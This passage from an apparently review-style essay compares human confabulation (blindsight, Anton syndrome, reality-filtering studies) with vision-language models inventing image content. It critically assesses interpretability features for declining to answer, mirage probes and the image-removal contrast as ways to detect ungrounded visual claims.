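All four correlations are weak. Even for the highest, mentions account for only about 9% of the variation in how much an object affected the answer. Models sometimes left out an object that had a strong effect and mentioned one that had little.

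Surprisingly, the explanations written after the answer were the better guide, in all eight models and on both datasets. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore still leave out what matters. But part of the gap may come from the measurement. In a control with one model, the editor reproduced 500 pictures without removing anything. This produced a change of 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.096 and 0.138 when an object was removed. More than half of the change in the reasoning-first condition could therefore have been unrelated to the object. That extra variation would weaken the correlation even if the two kinds of explanation were equally accurate. The reasoning tested was also prompted, with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off where possible.

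Some models can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason, which appears to show what evidence they are using. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two of these models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced the enlarged section with one from the wrong part of the picture, or put mistakes into the written reasoning. On a test of finding small details, wrong sections lowered accuracy by only 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, while written mistakes lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2.

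The researchers conclude that the models largely ignore the enlarged sections. This may be too strong, because they left the written reasoning unchanged when they replaced a section. If the model had already written that the enlarged sign was red, it could take the answer from its own words. It also still had the original picture. They got more direct evidence by giving GPT-4o only the enlarged sections. It answered 59% of the questions correctly from DeepEyes's sections and 41% from Pixel-Reasoner's, so many sections probably did not show what the question required. Liu, Pan and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded zooming in without checking whether the enlarged section was useful.

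Other work also gives reasons to be cautious about models' visual reasoning. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites a finding that models rarely mention misleading cues from an image in their reasoning traces, compared with misleading cues from the text. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that a model's visual reasoning steps are not always as accurate as its final answer, or the reverse. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a Qwen model was asked what some cows were eating and kept answering "hay" as the researchers blurred the picture, although the dataset's answer was grains. Its explanation changed from a description of the picture to the general fact that cows eat hay. This suggests that a model can produce an explanation to fit its answer, and the visual details in the first explanation may have had little to do with the answer.

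### How far blindsight is an apt comparison

Blindsight illustrates how a system can process information without reporting it, but it differs in an important way from what happened with the models that miscounted legs. D.B. showed that he had the information by guessing correctly. The Qwen models also had to commit to a single number, but they gave the wrong one even though the probe found the right one. A closer human parallel would be a brain scan from which researchers could decode a shape that the patient could neither name nor guess.

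The models would look more like D.B. if their second guesses were accurate. Researchers could show a model the edited ostrich and an ordinary one, tell it each time that "two" is wrong, and ask for another number. If it answered "three" only for the edited ostrich, its behaviour would depend on information that its first answer left out.

People with blindsight claim to see less than they can use, and their denials keep them from making false claims about what is there. In Hong and Quan's study, the black picture affected the models' output, as unseen shapes affected D.B.'s guesses, but the models responded with invented content. That makes them more like Anton patients, who claim to see more than they do.

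P.S.'s speaking hemisphere also produced a confident and mistaken account, but he is not a better match for the models, because surgery had cut that hemisphere off from the relevant picture. Nothing comparable separates a model's answer from its image tokens. Editing the ostrich moved Qwen's answer in the right direction, and directing attention to the object corrected some errors. In these models the connection between the picture and the answer is intact, but the visual evidence is often too weak to override the model's prior.

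## Checking a candidate answer before giving it

Even when a strong prior leads to a wrong answer, a later check could stop a person or a model from giving it. Two clinical accounts, both from research on memory, explain confabulation as the failure of such a check.

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalised after a brain aneurysm burst. She was convinced she worked there and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. Her belief fitted her past, but she failed to recognise that it no longer applied.

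### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce in response to questions or memory tests, from spontaneous ones, which they produce without prompting. An examiner can never be sure that nothing prompted the patient. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation. Six of the 16 patients with severe amnesia met this criterion. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words each patient added when recalling a word list.

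One of the six, a 58-year-old woman, added no wrong words. But one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy, although her children were all adults. Another patient, a 42-year-old woman, added 37 wrong words, compared with about one for healthy people, yet she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. Spontaneous confabulation is therefore not just a severe form of the provoked kind. *Forms of confabulation* (2012), a study of 29 patients with amnesia, also found that wrong words in a memory test occurred independently of other confabulations.

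Patients who added more wrong words also tended to recall more correct words after a delay, with a correlation of 0.76. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search their damaged memory more widely, which produces more false words as well as more correct ones.

### A test in which everything looks familiar

To find out what goes wrong in spontaneous confabulation, the researchers gave patients the same picture test twice.

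1. The patient sees a series of 120 pictures and says of each whether it has already appeared in the series. Eight pictures appear six times each and the other 72 appear once.
2. An hour later, the patient sees the same pictures again, with a different eight repeating. The instructions are to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second.

In the first run, a patient can rely on familiarity, because a picture that looks familiar has probably appeared before. In the second run every picture is familiar, so the patient has to judge whether it has appeared in this run. The score measures how much worse the patient does at this:

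score = (false alarms₂ / hits₂) − (false alarms₁ / hits₁)

A hit means correctly reporting that a picture has repeated within a run, and a false alarm means reporting a repetition when the picture is new to that run. A patient with 30 hits in each run, and with 3 false alarms in the first run and 15 in the second, would score 15/30 − 3/30, or 0.4.

All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy participant. They had done about as well as the other patients in the first run, so poor storage does not explain the difference. They remembered the pictures but mistook a memory from an hour earlier for one from the current run. The group was small, but Schnider reports that later studies found the same pattern, and that individual patients stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to do the task.

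### A filter that acts before recognition

Schnider attributes this ability to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the base of the frontal lobes. In his account, it works as a filter, marking thoughts that do not belong to present reality. Without the mark, a person treats any memory that comes to mind as current. Among patients of this kind without dementia or acute confusion, all those whose damage was confined to a known site had it in this area or in regions directly connected to it.

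The evidence on timing comes from recordings of electrical brain activity in healthy people. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures differed about 400 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In the second run, pictures that were new to the run produced a distinctive response earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds. *Simultaneous Reality Filtering and Encoding of Thoughts* cites studies that trace this signal to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. Schnider concludes that the brain decides whether a memory belongs to the present before the person recognises exactly what it is.

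The recordings do not fully support that conclusion. The pictures that produced the early signal were also the only ones for which relying on familiarity would give the wrong answer. The signal could therefore reflect a need to overrule familiarity for any reason, rather than a judgement about the present.

Schnider proposes that the filter uses the same signal that an animal's brain produces when an expected reward does not arrive. In one experiment, patients with amnesia had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target stopped appearing on the expected face. This signal would resemble the error signal in Michel and colleagues' account of how people notice a loss of vision.

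### A feeling of rightness, then a slower check

The neuropsychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa developed a rival account, called strategic retrieval. In their account, when a memory comes to mind, it first produces a rapid, intuitive feeling of rightness. If the feeling is weak, a slower process compares the memory with other knowledge and may start a new search. A person can confabulate because a false memory feels right and the slower check never starts, or because that check fails. The psychiatrist could have recalled her retirement, but if her plan to see patients felt right, she had no reason to question it.

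*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-damage studies, links confabulation to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, particularly its rear part. That region overlaps with the area Schnider identifies, so the location of the damage is not evidence for one account over another.

A treatment trial gives some support to the idea that people who confabulate have a working check they don't use. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that after treatment, patients confabulated less, were less certain of any remaining confabulations, and were more aware of their memory problems. Because the improvement took only about three weeks, the researchers argue that the injury had left some checking processes intact but unused. However, the patients also gave fewer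 answers after treatment, so some of the improvement may reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than better checking of each memory.

### Evidence that divides the accounts

In Schnider's view, confabulating patients fail to check whether a memory belongs to the present, while Moscovitch and Gilboa think they fail to check whether it is correct. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo (1997) tested confabulating patients on historical events as well as events from their own lives, and the patients confabulated about both. A failure to check whether a memory belongs to the present does not readily explain why they gave false accounts of history.

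Schnider also concedes that his picture test may predict confabulation poorly when all the patients in a study have the same disease or type of injury, as Gilboa's did. His own studies matched patients by the severity of their amnesia. The clear separation he found may depend partly on who was in the comparison group.

Other results support Schnider's account. His spontaneous confabulators did no worse than other patients on tests of planning and mental control, which is evidence against a general failure of slow, deliberate checking. The timing evidence also suggests two separate checks. When healthy people had to recognise that a picture only resembled one they had seen, the brain again responded at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but the electrical signal had the opposite polarity. Schnider accepts that both checks may fail in some patients. He also limits his account to patients who confuse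 reality, and reports that most people who confabulate only in conversation have a working filter. The two accounts are therefore partly compatible, since a faulty filter could explain the suitcase and faulty checking of content could explain other false answers.

The evidence gives less support to the older idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in their memory. In the 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues asked 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" On average, healthy people answered 0.8 questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. These differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took part. Two of them answered more questions than any healthy participant, and two others answered none. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites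 further studies in which confabulating patients did not invent answers to questions such as who was president of Mexico in 1975. Confabulating patients can therefore often decline to answer when nothing familiar comes to mind.

### Extending the accounts to sight

The evidence for both accounts concerns memory, so applying either to visual confabulation is an inference. JC, the blind man who told his wife that the house was a mess, may have remembered how the house once looked. If a filter failed to mark that memory as past, he could have mistaken it for what he was currently seeing. A false feeling of rightness could explain why the woman who described an exercise book was so sure of her description.

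The main difficulty is that the occipital damage typical of Anton syndrome is at the opposite end of the brain from Schnider's filter. This damage might deprive an intact filter of the signals it needs, but there is no direct evidence of this. Researchers could test the idea by giving blind patients a version of the repeated test with spoken words, which Schnider reports activate the same orbitofrontal area. If patients who denied their blindness made many more false alarms in the second run than patients who knew they were blind, the filter would become a plausible part of the explanation.

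### How a language model declines a question

Language models also sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have partly traced how. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into many components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, a vector that researchers can add to the hidden state to imitate the feature becoming more active:

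new hidden state = hidden state + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the change. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, an unknown-name feature was active for the made-up film title "20 Angry Men", while a known-name feature was active for the real title, "12 Angry Men".

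Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The researchers had found the features in a version of Gemma that had not yet had chat training, which suggests that chat training linked an existing familiarity signal to the tendency to decline.

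In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a related method to trace a larger part of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and apologised instead of answering. A group of "can't answer" features was apparently active by default for any user request. For Michael Jordan, features associated with familiar names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

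The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the required fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. For a less familiar researcher, it declined without any intervention.

These interventions show that the features influence whether the model answers, but they do not account for the whole decision. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the effects required changes far larger than the features' normal activity. Both studies examined models from 2024, and newer ones may work differently.

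### The search for a visual equivalent

A visual equivalent would make a model decline to answer when it had no image or could not make out the image, and would switch off when the image provided an answer. No known study demonstrates such a mechanism for a missing image, but three studies have found related signals for absent objects or for questions that do not fit the picture.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for individual units in LLaVA-1.5 that responded differently to a word depending on whether the picture showed what it named. A typical question would ask whether a dog was lying on a bed when the picture showed it in a meadow. They selected 900 such units from the middle layers, about 0.26% of the total, and either silenced them or doubled their activity.

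| | Correct "yes", item present | Correct "no", item absent |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Selected units silenced | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Selected units doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |

Changing randomly chosen units moved these figures by at most half a percentage point, so the selected units affect the answers. But they may only make the model more inclined to answer "no", whether or not the item is present. Silencing them raised the log-odds of "yes" by about 0.26 when the item was absent and 0.20 when it was present. The difference in percentages looks larger mainly because the model already answered "yes" to nearly every question about items that were present.

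*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used 452 photographs from which an editor had removed an essential part of an object. Nine models released in 2026 correctly reported that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for three human annotators. In a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states for edited and original photographs and added it to the hidden state in a late layer. This raised correct reports of absence from 27.9% to 65.2%, but also raised false reports about intact objects from 2.8% to 21.8%. The added vector made the model more likely to report an absence whether or not a part was missing, so a mechanism that checks each picture would have to be more selective.

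An experiment in the same paper resembles prompting a slower check. The researchers gave the nine models a made-up report that a detector had not found the part. When the report came before the question, average accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. When it came after the model had answered, together with a request to reconsider, accuracy rose to 66.1%. The request itself may have caused the additional improvement, and a model could also have deferred to the report without checking the picture. Even so, between 43.5% and 84.5% of each model's wrong answers remained wrong, and most models kept more than half of their errors.

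The closest match to the mechanism in Claude comes from Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*. They gave LLaVA-1.6 multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as an option. Some questions came with the wrong picture, asked about an absent object or made a false assumption, while others lacked the correct option. The researchers identified features that were active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" and others that were active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the first kind and weakened the second:

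new hidden state = hidden state + g × α × (declining direction − answering direction)

The value g lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the activity of the model's features for declining to answer, so the change is strongest when the model already shows signs of declining. On a separate test, the change raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which favors a balance between them, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. A simpler intervention that did not use separate features reached 38.2, so the features added little.

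It is also unclear what these features represent. Hasanov and colleagues selected them just before the model answered, and only from cases it answered correctly, so they may represent the decision to choose "Unanswerable" rather than the evidence behind it. The method worked better for questions that did not fit the picture than for those with the correct option missing. As the researchers conclude, this suggests that models have no single signal for every kind of unanswerable question.

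### An experiment on missing images

To find a mechanism that detects missing images, researchers could ask a model the same questions with a clear picture, with no picture, and with a picture too blurred to use, and also ask ordinary text questions that need no picture. The relevant feature would be active when a question required a picture and the picture was missing. A feature that was active for every message without an image would track only the absence of image tokens.

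Researchers should select the feature using both cases in which the model invented an answer and cases in which it admitted the problem. Otherwise they might find only a feature for the wording of the admission. Strengthening the feature should make the model report a missing image even when it had a clear one, and suppressing it should make the model describe images it never received. Random features should have neither effect, and nor should features for unknown names if the visual mechanism is separate.

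A further test would look for an equivalent of the Karpathy error. Standard medical wording might make a question about a chest X-ray seem familiar enough to switch off a refusal, while unusual wording of an equally difficult question might not. If so, models would invent more answers to the familiar questions, and suppressing the known-answer features would reduce the difference. This mechanism could help explain why models diagnose absent scans. But it might not exist in models whose training included no examples of missing images, since they may never have learned to decline by default.

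### Familiarity and source

The Karpathy error resembles what happened in the second run of Schnider's picture test. The patients had seen every picture before, but had to judge whether it had appeared in that run. Claude recognised Karpathy's name, but needed to know a particular paper. In both cases the sense of familiarity was accurate but did not answer the question. When nothing seemed familiar, the patients and Claude could decline to answer, as many of the patients did when asked about Princess Lolita and Claude did when asked about Michael Batkin.

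Claude's known-answer features can also be compared to the feeling of rightness in Moscovitch and Gilboa's account, because either can lead to an answer that hasn't been checked against the facts. But Claude's features have no established connection to a slower stage of verification, and suppressing them makes the model decline to answer rather than check more carefully.

No evidence connects these features to judgements about source, either. Ferrando and colleagues classified names by whether the model could recall facts about them, not by where those facts came from. In people, the connection is uncertain. *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring* found that people who more often remembered imagined items as seen had less activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers tentatively relate this to the feeling of rightness.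 But Schnider reports that standard source-memory tests do not distinguish confabulating patients from other patients with amnesia.

Researchers could look for such a connection by stating Michael Batkin's sport in a passage given to a model, showing it in a captioned photograph, or training the model on it beforehand. If the known-answer features were equally active in each case, their activity would indicate that an answer was available but not where it came from. If their activity varied consistently with the source, and changing that activity altered the model's report of where it had learned the fact, the mechanism would contribute to source monitoring as well as to the decision to answer.

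## Probes for ungrounded visual claims

A model that describes the banana in a photograph as yellow may be relying on the photograph, its training, or both. The answer is the same in each case, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to the answer's source, so researchers have to measure something else. The clinical accounts suggest four quantities, each with a possible counterpart in a model.

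| In people | In a model | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals arrive from the eyes | The model registers that it has an image | Train a probe on hidden states with and without an image |
| Sight and imagery both support a judgement | The image supplies part of the support for a claim | Compare the claim's probability with and without the image |
| Expected and actual input disagree | The image moves the model away from the answer it would otherwise give | Compare the probabilities of all the possible answers with and without the image |
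| The person judges where something came from | The model reports whether it read the claim from the image | Ask it, then change the image and check whether the report changes |

The presence of an image is the easiest of these to detect. Hong and Quan's probes distinguished black pictures from real ones almost perfectly, even though the models often described the black pictures. It is harder to determine how much an image contributed to a particular claim.

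### The image-removal contrast

For a single claim, the image-removal contrast is the difference between two log-probabilities:

contrast = log p(claim | image, question) − log p(claim | question)

Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.60 with the photograph of the banana and 0.55 without it. In natural logarithms, the contrast is log(0.60/0.55), or about 0.09. When asked about a mug in the same photograph, the model gives "green" a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.02 without it, so the contrast is log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4. The model is equally confident in both answers, but the photograph makes "green" 30 times as likely and "yellow" only 1.09 times as likely.

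The low value for "yellow" means that the model would probably have said "yellow" anyway, not that the banana is some other colour. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, an expected claim cannot have a high contrast, however much the model relies on the picture. A claim that starts at 0.55 has a maximum contrast of log(1/0.55), or 0.60. A high value does not mean that a claim is true either. If the mug is blue and the model misreads it as green, the contrast for "green" could still be 3.4.

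Negative values are more informative. The observer of the five-legged animal started with odds of 20 to 1 for four legs and ended with 2.5 to 1, so the probability of "four" fell from 0.95 to 0.71. The contrast is −0.29 for "four" and 1.79 for "five". The observer answered "four" even though the picture was evidence against that answer.

The average of the contrast over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities with the image, measures the mismatch between expectation and input. The mismatch is 0.31 for the blurred picture of the animal and 2.1 for the clear one. When the image is missing, both runs are identical and the mismatch is zero. A monitor that classified zero as normal would repeat the "no news is good news" error that Michel and colleagues attribute to patients. It would have to flag zero as a warning whenever a question required an image.

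The contrast also depends on how the model responds without the image. Suppose a second model behaves like the first, except that when the photograph is missing, it says so 90% of the time. The probability of "yellow" without the photograph falls to 0.055, and the contrast rises from 0.09 to 2.4. The photograph contributed no more to the answer than before, but the answer looks grounded because the model reports missing images. Comparing "yellow" only with other colours avoids this error, because declining to answer makes every colour less likely.

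### Labels from paired responses

Asadi and colleagues suggested a similar comparison as a diagnostic. They argue that if removing the image does not meaningfully change a model's responses, the model is not basing them on the image. *Mirage Probes* used this idea to label examples for a probe. The researchers gave a model each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image.

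- The response was mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts.
- It was non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty because the image was missing or declared the question impossible to answer.
- It was ambiguous if the model answered without the image but gave a different answer or used different words. The researchers left these cases out, because the change could reflect real use of the image or just another guess.

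A probe trained on such labels could learn to recognise topics or styles of response instead of ungrounded answers. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When some versions of a question produced mirage-like responses and others produced non-mirage-like ones, they kept one of each as a pair. The two examples in each pair had the same image and nearly the same question.

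The main results cover two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on three tests. They leave out a third model and a fourth test, which produced too few non-mirage-like responses. The researchers probed every layer of the language model, using the hidden states, the output of each attention head and the outputs of other components. They recorded these while the model processed the whole conversation, including its response, so the probes classify an answer after the model has written it.

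A single-state probe used the hidden state from the run with the image. A difference probe used that state minus the state from the run without the image. A third classifier received only the words of the response, to test how well the labels could be predicted without the model's internals. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy after training on the pairs.

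| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, single-state probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, difference probe | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Ovis, words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, single-state probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, difference probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen, words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

The single-state probes did better than the word-only classifier, though sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the difference was about one point, and the researchers had only 18 paired examples. Probes on individual attention heads reached 81% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, but that was the highest test result among all the heads and attention outputs. If 1,000 uninformative heads each classified 100 responses, the best would be right about 66% of the time by chance. The researchers averaged over several test sets, which reduces this effect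 but does not remove it.

On the larger set of unpaired responses, the word-only classifier was more accurate than every probe of a single hidden state, for both models and all three tests. For Qwen on MMMU-Pro, it was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the linear probe. A probe trained on unpaired examples may therefore only be detecting phrases that anyone could find by reading the response.

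Pairing does not remove every clue in the wording, either. The word-only classifier received the responses but not the questions, and rewording the question changed the label within a pair. A version that mentions "this X-ray" might prompt the model to report a missing image more often than one that asks only about pneumonia. The model's hidden states contain information about the question, so a probe could learn this difference in wording. Training a second word-only classifier on the questions would measure how well their wording alone predicts the label.

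The researchers also found no signal in the image encoder or the projector. In these models the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the question, so its output is the same for both members of a pair and no probe could tell them apart. The result therefore does not show that encoders work equally well on images that lead to grounded and ungrounded answers.

### Why the difference probe does so well

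The difference probe's scores of up to 97% are partly a consequence of the labels. A response is labelled non-mirage-like only if the model's other run produces a statement that the image is missing, and mirage-like only if the other run produces nearly the same text. The probe uses the difference between the two runs' hidden states. If those states include each run's own response, the probe could succeed just by detecting whether the two responses differ.

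The word-only classifier does not rule this out, because it received only the response from the run with the image. A classifier given both responses could apply the labelling rule and score close to 100% without any hidden states.

The description of the method does not specify which response the model processed in the run without the image. If the researchers used the same response in both runs, the problem would be smaller but would not disappear. A model that would have declined to answer without the image should assign a lower probability to a confident answer in that run, and its hidden states would probably reflect this. The label would again influence the difference between the states, even if the probe had detected nothing about how the model used the image.

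The difference probe also has the practical disadvantage of needing two runs of the model, and anyone who runs it twice can compare the responses directly, as the researchers did to make the labels. The probe would be useful only if it could resolve something the responses leave open, such as the ambiguous cases. The single-state probe scores lower but is potentially more valuable because it needs only one run.

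### Spurious images and textual biases

The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, the test about medical scans. *Mirage Probes* proposes that this is because there are two kinds of mirage response. With what the paper calls a spurious image, the model forms a false internal representation of visual content and answers from it. With textual bias, the model answers from the text without using visual representations. If the two kinds correspond to different directions in the hidden states, a test that mixes them would be harder for a single probe.

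To support this idea, the researchers measured how much the question alone helps the model find the correct answer:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The prior harnessing index (PHI) for Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning that the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. The researchers think it likely that mirage responses on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images.

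A second piece of evidence is weaker. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as requiring the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it also classified 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage-like responses this way, so the high figure reflects the test's questions and does not distinguish the two kinds of response. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that did and did not require the image, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%, although it should have risen if the split had separated two mechanisms.

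The split is plausible, since a model that invents a licence plate seems to be doing something different from one that recalls the colour of spinach. But a model can produce an invented detail one word at a time without forming anything like an image. To show that a model forms spurious images, researchers would have to find a representation of, say, a fracture at the point where the model processes a question about an absent X-ray, and show that removing it changes the description. The paper presents its proposal as a hypothesis that needs testing with such interventions. If it is correct, removing clues from questions would reduce only the textual biases.

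### Computational reality monitoring

Text-only models have a similar problem when they answer from a document that may also have been in their training data. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) approaches it with a method called computational reality monitoring, which is based on the source-monitoring framework. The method compares a model's hidden states with and without the document, whereas the framework uses the features of a memory.

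For each selected layer, the researchers subtract the hidden state at the last token without the document, h₀, from the state with it, h_d. They then measure how far this difference extends along a chosen direction v:

shift = (h_d − h₀) · v

By default, v is the direction along which the differences vary most. A simple classifier combines the shifts from the selected layers to estimate whether the document was in the model's training data.

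Yu and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 Wikipedia passages each. They report AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method scores a random passage from the training data higher than a random passage from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best of the older methods, which use only the probability the model assigns to the passage. Removing every feature measured from the model's output changed the new method's average AUC by less than 0.01, so nearly all of its signal came from the hidden states.

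Matching the passages by topic changed the AUC by at most 0.06 in three models, and the method also worked on summaries, questions and passages from books. But on one control dataset from the MIMIR collection, its AUC was only 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the members and non-members in that dataset coming from different sources. This explanation is puzzling, because such a difference usually makes two groups of documents easier to tell apart.

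Another possible explanation for the result on the main test is that the classifier detected how recent each passage was. The passages labelled as training data came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the rest came from after February 2018. Matching passages by topic would not remove this difference. The labels are also doubtful, since models released in 2024 were probably trained on many of the newer articles. If MIMIR contains no similar difference in date, this would also explain why the method failed there.

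Even with correct labels, the method would not identify the source of a particular answer, because a model may have read a document in training and still take its answer from the copy in its input. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". In their causal test, they added noise to blocks of layers, which lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 for most of the blocks they had chosen to test and by up to 0.41 for early layers. This shows where the classifier gets its information, but not whether the model uses that information to answer.

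The result is still relevant to images because the comparison is the same. For a visual version, researchers would have to know where each answer came from before training the probe, and match the two sources on date, topic and style.

### Locating the stage that failed

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a palace and asks which country it is in. The model may answer wrongly because the photograph is poor, because it does not recognise the palace, or because it has not learned or cannot recall where the palace is. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, trained separate probes for these possibilities in four open models. Unlike the probes in *Mirage Probes*, these probes read hidden states before the model writes anything.

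The researchers replaced each picture with a white canvas and discarded any question that one of the models still answered correctly. They used further tests to label the remaining questions. They counted a model as recognising the palace in the picture if it confirmed the right name and rejected three wrong ones. If it recognised the palace but gave the wrong country, they asked again with the name in the question. A correct answer then meant that the model had the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture.

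The table reports average precision-recall scores, for which guessing earns roughly the share of examples in the target category.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether damage to the picture prevented recognition | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model will answer correctly, having recognised the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
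| Whether it has the missing fact but cannot recall it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes for recognition and damage worked best on the last image token, and the other two on the final tokens of the prompt. This is consistent with a model first processing the picture and then retrieving facts about it. But the score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged the pictures in one category and left those in the other intact. The probe could distinguish the categories by detecting damage, regardless of whether the subject was still recognisable.

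Vo and colleagues also used the probes to choose a remedy for each predicted failure, such as repairing the picture or naming the subject. GPT-5 carried out the remedies, and the models' accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most cases, the largest share of this gain came from GPT-5 supplying relevant facts, so the improvement is a poor measure of the probes' accuracy. The probes for picture problems transferred better to a new dataset than those for missing facts. A probe for ungrounded claims may likewise transfer better if it detects a problem with the visual evidence than if it predicts whether the answer will be right.

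### Using the contrast while a model writes

Two methods from autumn 2026 apply the image-removal contrast during use, without training the model. SAFE, from *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), calculates the contrast for each token. It replaces the image features with zeros for the second run and makes low-contrast tokens less likely.

The contrast was a weak guide to whether an object was in the picture. On 50 photographs, its AUC for identifying invented objects was 0.588. Zhao and colleagues report that it did better than entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are, which scored 0.380, and confidence, which scored 0.401. But an AUC below 0.5 is worse than chance, and reversing such a signal makes it better than chance. Reversed, entropy and confidence would score 0.620 and 0.599, slightly better than the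 contrast.

The contrast also fell as the models wrote. In LLaVA's descriptions it averaged 0.39 in the first half and 0.07 in the second, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a weakening of visual grounding. Part of the fall may have a more harmless cause, since both runs receive the words the model has already written. Once the model has used the photograph to write "banana", the next mention is easy to predict without the photograph, even though the information originally came from there.

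On MMHal-Bench, a test with open-ended questions, SAFE scored 3.55, compared with 1.69 for the best alternative. The researchers advise caution because a single GPT-based judge scored only 96 responses. SAFE also wrote shorter image descriptions than a standard method. After the researchers corrected for length, its advantage nearly disappeared, with 16.0 invented tokens per 100 for SAFE and 16.2 for the standard method.

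Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, apply the contrast to whole sentences instead. The model writes its description normally. Their method keeps the first sentence, calculates the average contrast per token for each later one, and cuts the description off at the first sentence whose average is below a threshold. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5. SPICE measures how well a description matches ones that people wrote.

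| Threshold | Descriptions with an invented object | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.9% | 21.4 |
| 0 | 20.5% | 21.7 |
| 0.125 | 14.7% | 22.2 |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 21.7 |
| 1.0 | 6.5% | 21.3 |

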